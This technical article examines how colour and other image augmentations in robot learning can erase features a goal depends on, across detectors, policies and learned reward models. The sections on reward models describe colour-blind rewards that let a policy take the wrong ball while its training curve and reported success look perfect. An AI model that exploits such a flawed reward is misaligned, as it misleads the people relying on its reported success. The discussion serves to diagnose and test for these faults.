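The same control lets a designer leave the balls' colours unchanged. The harm domain randomization does to a goal defined by colour therefore depends on which objects the designer recolours and how much each colour can vary.

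### A detector that had to ignore colour

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate objects on a table from a single webcam image, using a separate network for each of eight shapes, such as a cone and a hexagonal prism. All the training images came from a simulator. In every image, the target, up to ten other objects, the table, the floor and the robot had new surfaces. Each surface had a plain random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern.

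The target's colour had no connection with its identity, so a network could learn to identify it only by size and shape. Invariance to colour is correct for this task, because a cone of any colour is still a cone. On 480 real photographs, the average error was about 1.0 cm when the target was alone, 1.2 cm when other objects were on the table and 1.6 cm when another object partly hid the target. A robot then used two of the most accurate networks to pick up objects in cluttered scenes and succeeded in 38 of 40 trials, even when the target was close to other objects of the same colour.

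The variety of textures mattered more than the variety of positions, at least in small training sets. With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped sharply if the simulator used fewer than 1,000 texture sets. With 1,000 texture sets, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000.

The same training would fail if colour defined the target. Tobin and colleagues minimized squared error, so a network that had to locate the red cube in a pair of equal-sized cubes would predict a point between them, like the hand that ended up between the two balls. They did run into a related problem when training at the usual learning rate, which often got stuck predicting the centre of the table for every object.

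### Keeping object colours within bounds

Some tasks in *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation* (Garcia, Strudel and colleagues, 2023) depend on colour. In one task, a robot arm has to stack a red cube on a green one. In another, it has to open a box that holds a red and a green cube and take out the red one. The researchers trained the policies in a simulator that randomized the textures of the robot, table, walls and floor, but not those of the objects. They varied the objects' colours slightly because simulated colours never exactly match real paint under real lamps.

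Finding the best range for these variations directly would have meant retraining a policy and testing it on the robot for every setting, so Garcia and colleagues used a simpler proxy task. A network predicts the positions of a green, a red and a yellow cube relative to the gripper, using images from two cameras. The cubes have the same shape and size, so the network can tell them apart only by colour. The researchers trained it in simulation with different settings and measured its error on 250 real images. They knew the true positions because the robot had placed the cubes.

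The error was lowest when hue varied by up to 0.05 in either direction and saturation and brightness by up to 0.1, on scales from 0 to 1. With larger variations the network confused the cubes, and with smaller ones it handled the differences between simulated and real colours poorly. A hue offset of 0.05 is 18 degrees, the same as LeRobot's default for whole images. If the cubes have pure hues, yellow is 60 degrees from both red and green, so their ranges would meet at an offset of 30 degrees. The best setting leaves a gap of 24 degrees between these neighbouring colours, but it would leave none between red and orange.

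Within these bounds, varying the colours improved performance on a task that required colour. Adding colour variations to random textures and lighting reduced the average error from 2.66 cm to 1.62 cm. Ordinary image augmentation had a much smaller effect on its own, reducing the error from 7.55 cm to 6.92 cm.

The final recipe also shifts the hue of the whole image by up to 0.05. A red cube in one image can then have the same hue as a yellow cube in another, but the gap of at least 24 degrees remains within each image. Adding this shift and changes in brightness, saturation, contrast and image position lowered the error from 1.33 cm to 0.95 cm.

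The settings carried over to the seven robot tasks. Policies trained with image augmentation alone failed all 140 trials. Adding random textures raised the success rate to 56%, and adding random lighting and object colours together raised it to 70%. The effect of colours in the robot trials therefore can't be separated from that of lighting, although lighting alone had not helped in the proxy task. In the box task, where the robot had to choose a cube by colour, successes fell from 16 to 15 out of 20, a drop too small to be evidence of harm. The full recipe, which also varied the camera position, succeeded about 90% of the time.

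Colour matters even more in *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021), where a robot must stack a red object on a blue one, with a green object also present. In the harder version of the task, the training scenes draw all three shapes from a set of 103, and any shape can have any colour. This allows $103^3 = 1{,}092{,}727$ combinations, and only colour determines which object goes on top.

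Their simulator gives other surfaces a random colour or one of 117 textures. It never puts a texture on the three objects, and it keeps the hue of each within a fixed range. Image augmentation then shifts the hue of the whole picture by up to 1/24, or 15 degrees if this is a fraction of the colour circle:

| Object | Hue in the simulator | Hue after the image-wide shift |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −35° to 35° | −50° to 50° |
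| Green | 95° to 165° | 80° to 180° |
| Blue | 200° to 270° | 185° to 285° |

The hue ranges never overlap, though green and blue come within 5 degrees of each other. Saturation also helps distinguish the objects, which have a saturation of at least 0.5, from their surroundings. Other surfaces with plain colours have red, green and blue values between 128 and 255, which limits their saturation to just under 0.5. A plain red wall is therefore always paler than the red object, at least before lighting and shadows are applied.

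Trained only in simulation, the policy succeeded in 51.9% of trials on the real robot with shapes it had never encountered. Choosing the top and bottom objects at random would give the right pair one time in six, so the policy clearly used colour. Lee and colleagues chose the ranges for image augmentation by eye and did not test wider ranges for the objects. Their results show that the ranges were narrow enough to keep colour usable, but not how much wider they could have been.

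### Sticker colours on a Rubik's cube

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, provide the starkest evidence that a model trained in simulation needs randomization. Their system includes a vision network that estimates the cube's position, its orientation and the angles of its faces from three camera images. They trained it entirely on simulated images, with and without domain randomization:

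| Average error | With randomization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation, simulated images | 6.52° | 3.95° |
| Orientation, real images | 7.81° | 128.83° |
| Position, simulated images | 2.63 mm | 2.97 mm |
| Position, real images | 6.47 mm | 69.40 mm |

Without randomization, the network estimated orientation better in simulation, but on real images its estimates were no better than random guesses, which are off by about 126.5 degrees on average. This comparison removed every kind of randomization at once, including lighting, camera position and background, so it does not isolate the effect of varying the cube's colours.

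Varying those colours too much would also have caused problems. Without its colours, a solved cube looks the same in 24 different orientations, except for marks such as the small notch the researchers cut in each centre sticker of one of their cubes. If the simulator had given every face a random colour, the network would have had little besides such notches to tell the orientations apart.

The paper's appendix lists a "Material Fixed Hue Randomizer", with a separate maximum change, or radius, for hue, saturation and brightness. The name and the radius suggest that each material keeps roughly its own hue. But the appendix gives no numerical limits or list of affected materials, so it is unclear how far the sticker colours could shift. The appendix also lists hue shifts of the whole image.

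The training procedure adjusted the ranges automatically, starting each at zero. It repeatedly set one property to the edge of its current range and measured how often the network's estimates met all the accuracy targets, such as an orientation error below 5 degrees. It widened the range if more than 70% of the estimates met the targets and narrowed it if fewer than 30% did. If the sticker colours had moved so far that the network confused them, its accuracy would have dropped and the range would have stopped growing.

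This safeguard works because the cube's orientation depends on its colours. If the training objects all had different shapes, the procedure could keep widening the colour range, even if the robot later had to choose between two objects of the same shape.

### Recolouring recorded demonstrations

A video of a real robot has no separate objects for a simulator to recolour, but a video generator can redraw it. In *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model describes a recorded demonstration, then changes one detail of the description, such as the colour of a bowl. A video generator redraws both camera views to match the new description. It follows the outlines in the original frames, so objects stay roughly where they were and the recorded actions still apply.

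The vision-language model then rewrites the instruction to match the new description. If the description mentions a red metal bowl, "pick up the black bowl" becomes "pick up the red metal bowl". This is like swapping "left" and "right" in a mirrored demonstration. The policy learns what another colour word means from the new example, whereas it would learn to ignore colour if only the image changed.

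Kim and colleagues tested this with 43 demonstrations of a robot putting a red cube on a tray. They redrew each demonstration once with a blue cube and an instruction that named blue. Then they put a red and a blue cube on the table and instructed the robot to pick up the blue one. The policy trained only on the original recordings failed all 21 trials. The policy trained on both the original and redrawn recordings succeeded in 9, delivering the blue cube each time. With the original red cube and instruction, the policy trained on both sets succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, and the policy trained only on the originals succeeded in 14. That difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.34$).

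The result is weaker evidence of understanding colour words than it may seem, because the researchers only asked for the blue cube when both cubes were on the table. A policy that had learned to choose blue cubes regardless of the instruction would have done just as well. Asking for the red cube in the same scenes would distinguish the two explanations.

On another robot, the researchers used the method to make colour irrelevant. They recorded 100 demonstrations of tasks with black objects, such as putting a slipper on a shelf, and redrew each demonstration seven times in other colours. Successes rose from 0 to 19 out of 40 on recoloured objects and stayed about the same on black ones, going from 21 to 23 out of 40.

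The main weakness is that the model rewrites the instruction from the edited description without checking the finished video. If the description specifies a blue cube but the generator draws a red one, the instruction will name the wrong colour. The generator can also change things that the edited description left unchanged, because it starts from random noise and receives only the outlines of the original frames. Areas without the edited object changed at least as much as areas with it, so an edit meant for the background could recolour a bowl that the instruction still describes as black. Kim and colleagues suggest, as a next step, checking the video before rewriting the instruction.

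Their simulated tests would probably miss such mismatches. On LIBERO, a policy trained on equal parts recorded and redrawn demonstrations succeeded in 96.5% of trials, against 96.9% with recordings alone, but LIBERO rarely requires a robot to choose by colour. On LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered scenes and instructions, redrawing raised the overall success rate from 82.3% to 85.5%. Performance fell most on reworded instructions, which the researchers attribute to differences in wording between the rewritten training instructions and the test.

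### When two cameras disagree

*ReShoot* redraws each camera's view separately, using the same description and random seed to encourage matching colours. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, tested whether a mismatch would matter. They replayed recorded demonstrations in a simulator and changed the images from each of two cameras, one watching the whole scene and one on the robot's wrist.

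In one experiment they recoloured the object to be grasped with probability one half. For some policies, the object's colour always matched across the two camera views during training. For others, the simulator decided separately for each camera whether to recolour the object and which colour to use, so a bowl could be green in one view and yellow in the other. Each camera on its own showed the same mix of colours in both conditions. Averaged over seven tasks, success was 1.85 percentage points higher with independent colours (90% interval −0.69 to +4.63), so the mismatch did little or no harm on average.

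This experiment compares shared with independent recolouring. Both conditions changed the object's colour, so the experiment does not measure how much recolouring itself reduces performance. The tasks also did not require the robot to choose by colour. Each policy learned a single task, and the simulator recoloured identical objects together, so colour could not distinguish a target from another object of the same kind. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that colours may need to match across cameras when colour matters to the task.

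Colour does matter in *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for following instructions. One of its tasks puts a target next to two objects of the same category that differ from it in properties such as colour, size, shape or material, and the instruction names the relevant property. Random textures could do as much harm as random colours, by making a wooden bowl look like a metal one. Limiting changes in hue would not prevent this, so a designer would have to protect every property that an instruction might name, or update the instruction when the property changes.

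Jiang and colleagues found a larger drop in success when they changed where the target appeared. In the wrist camera's view, they drew it 10 cm from its true position but kept the recorded actions. Training on these images lowered the success rate by 5.5 points. Much of this drop came from one task, putting a can of soup and a can of tomato sauce in a basket, where success fell from 82.9% to 53.0%. Without that task, the drop in the average raw success rate shrinks from 5.6 points to 1.5.

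A more careful comparison moved the target by 10 cm in both camera views, in the same direction for some policies and in perpendicular directions for others. Each camera's errors were the same in both cases, but success was 3.3 points lower when the directions differed (90% interval 0.6 to 6.3), so the disagreement about position was itself harmful.

In these tasks, the recorded movement is correct for a bowl of any colour, but not for a bowl 10 cm from where the gripper closes. Jiang and colleagues do not conclude that position always matters more than colour, because there is no common scale for comparing a 10 cm displacement with a change of colour.

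## Reward models that cannot see what the goal depends on

In the robot experiments described so far, a researcher watching the arm or a simulator with access to every object's position judged whether the robot had succeeded, so altering the camera images could not change the judgement. Ma and colleagues also separate reward from images in their general description of visual reinforcement learning, where all visual variants of an environment share one underlying reward and only the images differ. A learned reward model, however, calculates the reward from images, so if augmentation has made the model invariant to colour, the reward no longer depends on colour.

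### Two balls with the same reward

Suppose a robot should pick up the red ball and leave the blue one. The table compares the true reward with the scores of two reward models that ignore colour. One model learned from successes and from failures in which the robot picked up nothing. The other also learned from failures in which the robot picked up the blue ball, which were as common as successes.

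| Outcome | True reward | Colour-blind model, no blue-ball failures in training | Colour-blind model, blue-ball failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball picked up | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue ball picked up | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing picked up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the true reward, a policy that chooses between the balls at random earns 0.5 on average, so its training curve levels off at half the maximum and the designer can see that something is wrong. If the reward comes from the model trained without blue-ball failures, the same policy earns 1 and the curve looks perfect. If the designer also uses that model to count successes, the reported success rate is 100%.

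The policy may be able to tell the colours apart, but it gets no extra reward for doing so. It can even do worse than chance. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching a ball ten steps sooner increases its discounted reward by about 11%, so the policy learns to take the nearer ball. If the nearer ball is usually blue, the robot fails most of the time.

Adding blue-ball failures to the training data lowers the score for both balls to 0.5, the average of the conflicting labels, so the reward model still doesn't distinguish between them. The fault does become easier to find, because the training curve levels off at 0.5. With or without these failures in the data, a person who watched a few trials would quickly notice the problem.

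This example is an inference from related evidence. Watanabe and colleagues measured colour loss in policies, and Price and Damen measured left-right confusion in video classifiers. Reward models use similar networks and training, so they can probably fail in the same way. A direct test would train one reward model with the augmentation and one without, train a policy on each, and count how often the robot takes the wrong ball.

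### Success classifiers

The simplest reward model is a classifier that labels a camera image as success or failure. *PAKT* (2026) trains robots on tasks such as inserting a memory module. To collect data for its classifier, a person steered the robot through short attempts and held down a button to mark the successful frames. This gave about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures per task. The developers included near misses, such as half-inserted modules and contact with the wrong slot, to reduce false positives. They then froze the classifier and used it only to calculate rewards.

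The same approach would suggest adding images of a blue ball in the gripper, labelled as failures. But suppose training also shifted hue by any amount around the colour circle. If the wrist-mounted camera showed only the ball in the gripper, the classifier could not tell from the altered images which ball it was. With the other ball also in view, it could in principle still use the difference in hue. Random image shifts could likewise make an attempt that used the wrong slot look like a success, as with the two slots on the bare table.

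### Comparing the scene with a picture of the goal

A designer can also specify a goal with a picture. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) learns a distance between the current camera image and a goal image, and the robot takes the action that should reduce this distance the most. The distance serves as a reward. If the goal image shows a red ball on a tray, the colour of the ball now on the tray helps show whether the robot has succeeded.

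Training can alter the two images in the same way or separately. Let $c$ be the hue of the ball on the tray and $g$ the hue of the ball in the goal picture, and shift the two images by $a$ and $b$ degrees. The difference in hue becomes

$$(c + a) - (g + b) = (c - g) + (a - b)$$

With a shared shift, $a$ equals $b$ and the difference stays the same, however large the shift. Separate shifts can make a matching pair look mismatched or a mismatched pair look matched. If each shift can be any angle on the colour circle, every difference is equally likely for both kinds of pair, so the ball's hue is no longer evidence of success unless other objects in the two images show how far each image has shifted.

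Separate shifts over a limited range weaken the evidence without removing it. Suppose each shift is uniformly distributed between $-w$ and $w$, half the training pairs match, and in the other half the wrong ball is $D$ degrees further round the circle than the goal. Suppose also that goals come in every hue, so only the difference is informative. The differences for matching pairs then form a triangular distribution centred on 0, and those for mismatched pairs form one centred on $D$. Where they overlap, even the best model makes mistakes, and its error is

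$$\frac{(4w - D)^2}{32w^2}$$

for $D$ up to $4w$. With $w$ at 36 degrees, this gives the errors below. The last two columns show how an ideal model trained on these pairs would score unaltered ones.

| Wrong ball, when the goal is red | Lowest error, shared shift | Lowest error, separate shifts | Score for the right ball | Score for the wrong ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange (30° away) | 0% | 31.3% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
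| Yellow (60° away) | 0% | 17.0% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Green (120° away) | 0% | 1.4% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The correct ball, red, still gets a higher reward than the orange one, but the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.26. With a difference that small, a policy could choose an orange ball that was much easier to reach.

*GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) studies systems in which an image generator draws how the scene should look a moment later and a policy moves the robot toward that picture. The generated pictures often differ from camera images in colour, contrast, sharpness and the shapes of objects. Standard practice applies the same random changes to the current image and the goal image, which does not prepare the policy for such differences. *GHIL-Glue* therefore gives each image its own random crop, brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Its hue setting of 0.1 corresponds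 to 36 degrees if it is a fraction of the colour circle.

They also trained a classifier to predict whether moving from the current image to a generated one would make progress on the instruction, and used it to pick the best of several generated pictures. It is the closest part of the system to a reward model, and they mention that earlier work used a similar classifier as a reward. They tested the method on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot tries to follow five instructions in a row:

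| Changes to the policy's two images | Changes to the classifier's two images | Average instructions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | No classifier | 2.94 |
| Separate | No classifier | 3.51 |
| Shared | Shared | 2.96 |
| Shared | Separate | 2.93 |
| Separate | Shared | 3.56 |
| Separate | Separate | 3.69 |

Most of the gain came from changing the policy's images separately. Doing the same for the classifier added 0.13. On a real robot, the full method raised successes from 65 to 84 out of 120.

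With another generator, UniPi, separate changes alone helped little, raising the average from 1.02 to 1.10. This fits the explanation that separate changes help with differences between generated pictures and camera images, because UniPi's policy compares two generated frames. The experiments varied all the changes together, so they don't show the effect of hue on its own.

Some tasks required the robot to identify an object by colour, such as the CALVIN instruction to push the red block left, but they did not require the colours in the two images to match exactly. In the test environment, the generator often drew objects in the wrong colours and shapes, which would mislead a policy that relied on an exact match. The policy receives only the two images, not the instruction, so it can work out which block to push from which one has moved in the generated image. Hatch and colleagues report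 averages over all the tasks, which do not show whether separate changes made the robot choose the wrong block more often.

If the goal picture showed which balls belonged on a tray, a difference in hue would mean failure, whereas in GHIL-Glue it was often just a drawing error. Cropping the two images separately can also obscure position. GHIL-Glue's crops keep 80% to 100% of the image's area, so a central object can shift by more than a tenth of the frame's width between the two images. This would make a reward for putting a cup in an exact place less precise.

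### Action classifiers trained on human videos

*Concept2Robot* (Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2020) took its reward from a classifier that recognizes actions in videos of people. It trained a separate policy for each task to maximize the classifier's score, then trained a single policy to imitate them all.

The classifier in *Concept2Robot* distinguishes the 174 actions in the Something-Something dataset. Price and Damen found that training a network on flipped clips from this dataset without changing their labels made it confuse left and right. A classifier with that fault would give similar scores to pushes in either direction, so a robot could push the wrong way and still earn a high reward. The final policy would copy the mistake even though it never uses the classifier. Whether this applies to *Concept2Robot* depends on how flips were handled in its classifier's training. Price and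 Damen did not train robots with their classifiers, so the effect on robot behaviour is a prediction.

*Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) presents DVD, a network trained to judge whether two videos show the same task. A person demonstrates a task on video, and a second model predicts what the camera would show for many possible sequences of robot actions. The robot carries out one of the sequences whose predicted videos best match the demonstration.

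DVD was trained on clips of 20 to 40 frames, rotated by up to 15 degrees in either direction and cropped to a square, but not flipped or recoloured. *rQdia* (2025) warns that rotating an image may change the reward if an agent earns it by moving right. At 15 degrees the risk is small, because a push to the right keeps 97% of its sideways movement. The square crop removes a third of the width of DVD's simulated robot images, so it can remove an object at the side.

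Shortening the clips can also make a label wrong. In one class of the human videos, people poke something so lightly that it does not move. In another, they push something so that it moves slightly. If a clip of a push ends before the object moves, it could belong to either class.

In a real-robot experiment, Chen and colleagues trained DVD with robot demonstrations of closing a cabinet and pushing an object from left to right, then used it to make the robot push a tissue box to the left. The version trained with six kinds of human task succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 5 for random actions. Versions trained with two, nine and twelve kinds succeeded in 7, 11 and 9 trials. The best result suggests that the reward retained some information about direction. However, DVD uses a frozen encoder pretrained on Something-Something, so what it can learn about direction also depends on that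 pretraining.

Chen and colleagues also tested the *Concept2Robot* classifier in simulation. It did particularly well on the task of pushing a cup away, but only because the robot often did this whatever the task was. This shows how a reward that barely distinguishes between tasks can look good on one of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier needed some robot data, so the result is not evidence about augmentation.

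### Preferences between two clips

In preference-based learning, a teacher compares two short clips of behaviour and marks the better one. A reward model $r$ then learns to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 0 is

$$P = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t r(s_t^0, a_t^0)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t r(s_t^1, a_t^1)\right)}$$

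where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, developed what they believe was the first augmentation specifically for learning rewards. They crop both 60-step clips in a comparison to random stretches of 45 to 55 steps and keep the teacher's preference. The two stretches can start at different points but have the same length, because the model compares total rewards.

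The preference can become wrong if it depends on a brief event. If all lengths and starting points are equally likely, an event that happens only in the last step remains in about 10% of the cuts. This could matter for a robot that drops a ball into the right bin at the last moment, but it hardly matters for walking, where one stretch looks much like another.

Cutting the clips helped in the experiments, as did a second technique that adds unlabelled clips. With both, a simulated robot learned to open a window from 400 comparisons, while the method that SURF builds on needed 2,500. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward, and Park and colleagues measured true performance, so they would have detected a reward model that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Designers who learn a reward because they have no true one cannot check this way.

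Park and colleagues left image augmentation for future work. Colour shifts would need more care here than with goal images, because giving both clips the same shift does not preserve the comparison. The reward model scores each clip separately. Suppose each clip shows only the ball in the gripper, and the teacher prefers red to blue. Shifting both clips by 240 degrees turns this into a preference for blue over green, and shifting them by 120 degrees turns it into a preference for green over red. The reward would have to satisfy

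$$r(\text{red}) > r(\text{blue}) > r(\text{green}) > r(\text{red})$$

which is impossible. If all shifts are equally common, the best fit gives every hue the same reward.

SURF's technique for unlabelled clips could then reinforce the error. It labels pairs of clips with the reward model's predictions and keeps only those with a confidence above 99% or 99.9%, depending on the task. A colour-blind model would have low confidence about two clips that differed only in colour, so SURF would discard that pair. But the model might predict with high confidence that a quick grasp of the blue ball is better than a slow grasp of the red one, and it would then be trained on that prediction.

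### Augmentation in recent reward models

The experiments on GHIL-Glue, DVD and SURF did not include the direct test with two balls. More recent reward models often estimate progress throughout a task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a success signal at the end cannot show whether the robot is currently advancing, standing still or undoing earlier progress.

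To protect the goal, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) makes only small changes to the colour, saturation or brightness of one or two objects other than the target, and keeps the original progress value. It can also add or remove background objects, but never removes an object or container that the task needs. These limits would protect the red ball in the two-ball task, but the colour rule needs a broad definition of "target". If the instruction is to put a cup beside the green plate, the plate's colour matters too, even though the robot moves only the cup.

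Some augmentations change the progress value or the success label. Robohub's *Teaching robot policies without new demonstrations* (2025) presents ReWiND, which learns a reward from demonstrations and uses it to teach a robot new tasks from written instructions. ReWiND creates failed attempts by playing part of a demonstration backwards and lowering the progress value as it plays. Lowering the value is correct for putting a cup on a shelf but would be wrong for stirring soup, which looks much the same in both directions.

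*RoboJev* (2026), an open model that judges whether a robot has succeeded, trains partly on data from an earlier project that used counterfactual instructions. For example, a video of a robot picking up the red ball could be paired with the instruction to pick up the blue one and labelled "failure". Such pairs make the correct label depend on the colour word, but large hue shifts would undo this by making the ball's colour unreliable.

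Robustness tests can favour a model that ignores colour. *RARM* (2026) altered one successful attempt with glare, a green tint, a black box or a change of perspective, then estimated its progress by comparing it with an unaltered demonstration. The estimates remained coherent under all four changes. A model that ignores colour would also pass the tint test, because the robot had handled the right object. An attempt with an object of the wrong colour would distinguish that model from one that uses colour.

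*Robometer* (2026) includes examples of what it calls semantic failures, in which a robot moves smoothly but does something other than the instructed task. Predicted progress stays low throughout these examples, which shows that a reward model can reject competent but wrong behaviour. They don't show how reliably it does so when only colour differs.

*TOPReward* (2026) does not train a reward model. It calculates scores from the probabilities that a general vision-language model assigns to words, so the designer cannot erase colour through augmentation at this stage. On a real robot, *TOPReward* used these scores to weight demonstrations of stacking a red cube on a green one. The partial-success score over 10 trials rose from 1 to 2.33, but that is few trials, and it does not distinguish wrong colours from clumsy stacking.

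In a larger test with 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, *TOPReward* scored 0.965, where 1 means that every success ranks above every failure and 0.5 is chance. A score this high does not necessarily rule out that the model ignores colour. If a tenth of the failures differed from successes only in the colour of the object, a model that ignored colour could still score 0.95 by ranking all the other failures correctly.

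## Tests that reveal an erased feature

A high average score can hide the loss of a feature if few test cases depend on that feature. The most direct test is to change only the suspect feature so that the correct answer changes, then check whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

### Swapping the feature

With a red and a blue ball on the table, a tester can exchange the balls and repeat the instruction, or leave the balls in place and name the other colour. Doing both separates faults that one swap alone can miss:

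| What the robot does | Balls exchanged, same instruction | Same scene, other colour named |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the ball of the named colour | Reaches to the other side | Reaches to the other side |
| Always reaches left | Reaches to the same side | Reaches to the same side |
| Always takes the red ball | Reaches to the other side | Reaches to the same side |

A robot that always takes the red ball can distinguish colours but ignores the instruction, so a milder augmentation would not fix the problem. This robot would pass a test that only asked for red.

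Karim and colleagues tested two simple versions of *AlphaNav* by swapping "left" and "right" in the first clause of the instruction. They kept the building and starting point the same and counted how often the first turn reversed, using the 389 episodes whose first clause contained a direction word. In the simplest version, 44% of first turns reversed and the success rate fell by 8.5 percentage points. In the other version, which was also trained with random starting directions and with clauses such as "Turn around" added to the instruction, 21% reversed and the success rate fell by 4.1 points.

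These figures are hard to judge on their own, because even a policy that understood every word would not reverse every turn. It can't turn right if the only door is on the left, and some direction words describe a landmark instead of a turn. The version that reversed less often also succeeded more often on the full set of routes (43.0% against 39.4%), so a low reversal rate doesn't prove damage. Neither version was trained on mirrored images, so this test doesn't measure the effect of mirroring. Measuring it would require running the same episodes with policies trained with and without mirrored images.

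A swap test of a reward model needs no new robot trials. *CriticHack* (2026) took 3,584 recorded attempts to open a drawer and rescored them with *Robometer*, changing only the instruction. With an unrelated instruction to pick up a cup, the average score fell below 0.02 for both successes and failures, so *Robometer* does use the instruction. But when the instruction named the other drawer, scores rose for attempts that had opened the originally requested drawer and hardly changed for attempts that had opened the newly named one.

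The researchers then subtracted each attempt's score under the wrong drawer's name from its score under the right one. If the model connected the name to the drawer, this difference would be larger for successes than for attempts on the wrong drawer. When a success was paired at random with a wrong-drawer attempt, the success had the larger difference only 19% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *CriticHack* does not trace this fault to augmentation, and suggests that the model needs training examples of the same action on a different object.

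### Robustness tests that reward the fault

A robustness test usually changes an input and counts an unchanged output as correct. If the change also alters the right answer, the test rewards a harmful invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. It is an input $x^*$ made from $x$ such that

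$$o(x) \neq o(x^*) \quad \text{while} \quad G(x) = G(x^*)$$

where $o$ is the correct answer, for example according to a person, and $G$ is the model's output or the activity of one of its layers. The pair is like a collision, except that the model itself, and not an augmentation, treats the two inputs as the same.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such examples from handwritten digits. They tried to turn one digit into another by changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then tested a published model that had been mathematically proven to keep its correct answer for 87% of the test digits under any change of this size.

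The model gave the original label for 96% of 100 digits that a program had altered, which would show excellent robustness if the digits still looked the same to people. But people read 37 of them differently after the change, and the model agreed with people on only 63% of the 100. On 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The proof behind the model's robustness guarantee was valid, but the guarantee was based on the assumption that a change this small could not produce a different digit.

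More robust models generally agreed with people less often. On digits altered so that people read them differently, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five models built for robustness agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Adding small rotations and shifts to the robustness training improved agreement, although the networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary one. A correct invariance can therefore reduce a wrong one, perhaps because it stops the model from relying on accidental cues. One such cue is the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and survives large changes to the image.

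A tester who shifts the hue of a scene and expects the robot to reach for the same ball as before is relying on the same assumption as the guarantee, that the shift doesn't change which ball is correct. Someone has to look at the altered scene to determine the expected answer.

### Removing the feature

If swapping is impractical, a tester can remove the feature and see whether performance drops, as in Watanabe and colleagues' greyscale test. If performance doesn't change, the policy does not need the feature on those tasks, which is harmless unless some other goal depends on the feature. A drop is harder to interpret because the altered images are also unfamiliar to the policy.

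Jiang and colleagues blacked out one camera's image at a time. For policies trained with randomized surroundings, success fell by 56.2 points without the wrist camera and by 15.3 without the other camera. For policies whose training images had shown the target 10 cm out of place in the wrist view, it fell by 42.9 and 32.8 points, respectively. These policies seem to have learned to rely less on the misleading wrist view and more on the other camera. All the policies were tested on the same unfamiliar black images, so comparing them is more informative than any single drop, though the researchers warn that the comparison does not prove a shift inside the model.

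Replacing the feature with an ordinary but uninformative value avoids some of this problem. For the two-ball task, a tester could use two red balls. If the robot reliably grasps one but fails on grey images, the greyness itself is probably causing the failure.

Giving a policy a false value for a feature can also show that the policy uses it. When Jiang and colleagues displaced the target in the wrist view during testing but not training, success fell by 33.3 points on average. It fell by 80 points on the task with two cans but did not fall on one of the bowl tasks (92.1% before, 95.0% after). The same kind of policy can depend heavily on a feature in one task and not need it in another, so the test has to include the task that matters.

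Removing a feature can also fail to reveal that a policy sometimes uses it. *When Vision Overrides Language* found that robot policies kept high success rates on LIBERO with no instruction, which alone would suggest that they ignored language. But when the policies were given a different instruction in a familiar scene, their grasps spread around both the object it named and the object from the usual task, which showed that they followed language part of the time.

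### Sorting the failures

A robot that drops the right ball and one that delivers the wrong ball both fail the task, but only the second may have lost colour information. *InstructMove* (Zhao et al.) gives half a point for bringing the gripper close to the requested object and half for lifting it. Reaching a distractor suggests that the policy misunderstood the instruction, while reaching the right object but failing to lift it suggests poor control. One policy tested, GR00T N1.7, reached the right object fairly often but rarely lifted it, so a plain success rate would have greatly understated its ability to follow instructions.

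An erased feature should show up as a rise in wrong-object failures after augmentation, without a similar rise in other failures. Reaching scores also need to be compared with chance. In *InstructMove*'s attribute task, which has three objects of one category, a policy that picked at random would reach the target about a third of the time. Sorting failures by type reveals little if the robot seldom reaches any object, and a wrong choice alone doesn't show whether the robot failed to see the colour or failed to use the colour word.

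Image classification has a larger version of the same problem. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and varied how small a random crop could be:

| Smallest crop, as a share of the image | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
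|---|---|---|---|
| 8% (the usual setting) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |

The harsher crops raised average accuracy by about 2 points but lowered it by about 5 in the harmed classes. Some of that harm came from the labels. ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for instance, and strong crops only change which of the two the network predicts. Counting every label that fitted a picture as correct reduced the average drop in accuracy in the 50 worst-hit classes from 5 points to 1. The remaining harm included real confusions, such as those between bath towels and pillows.

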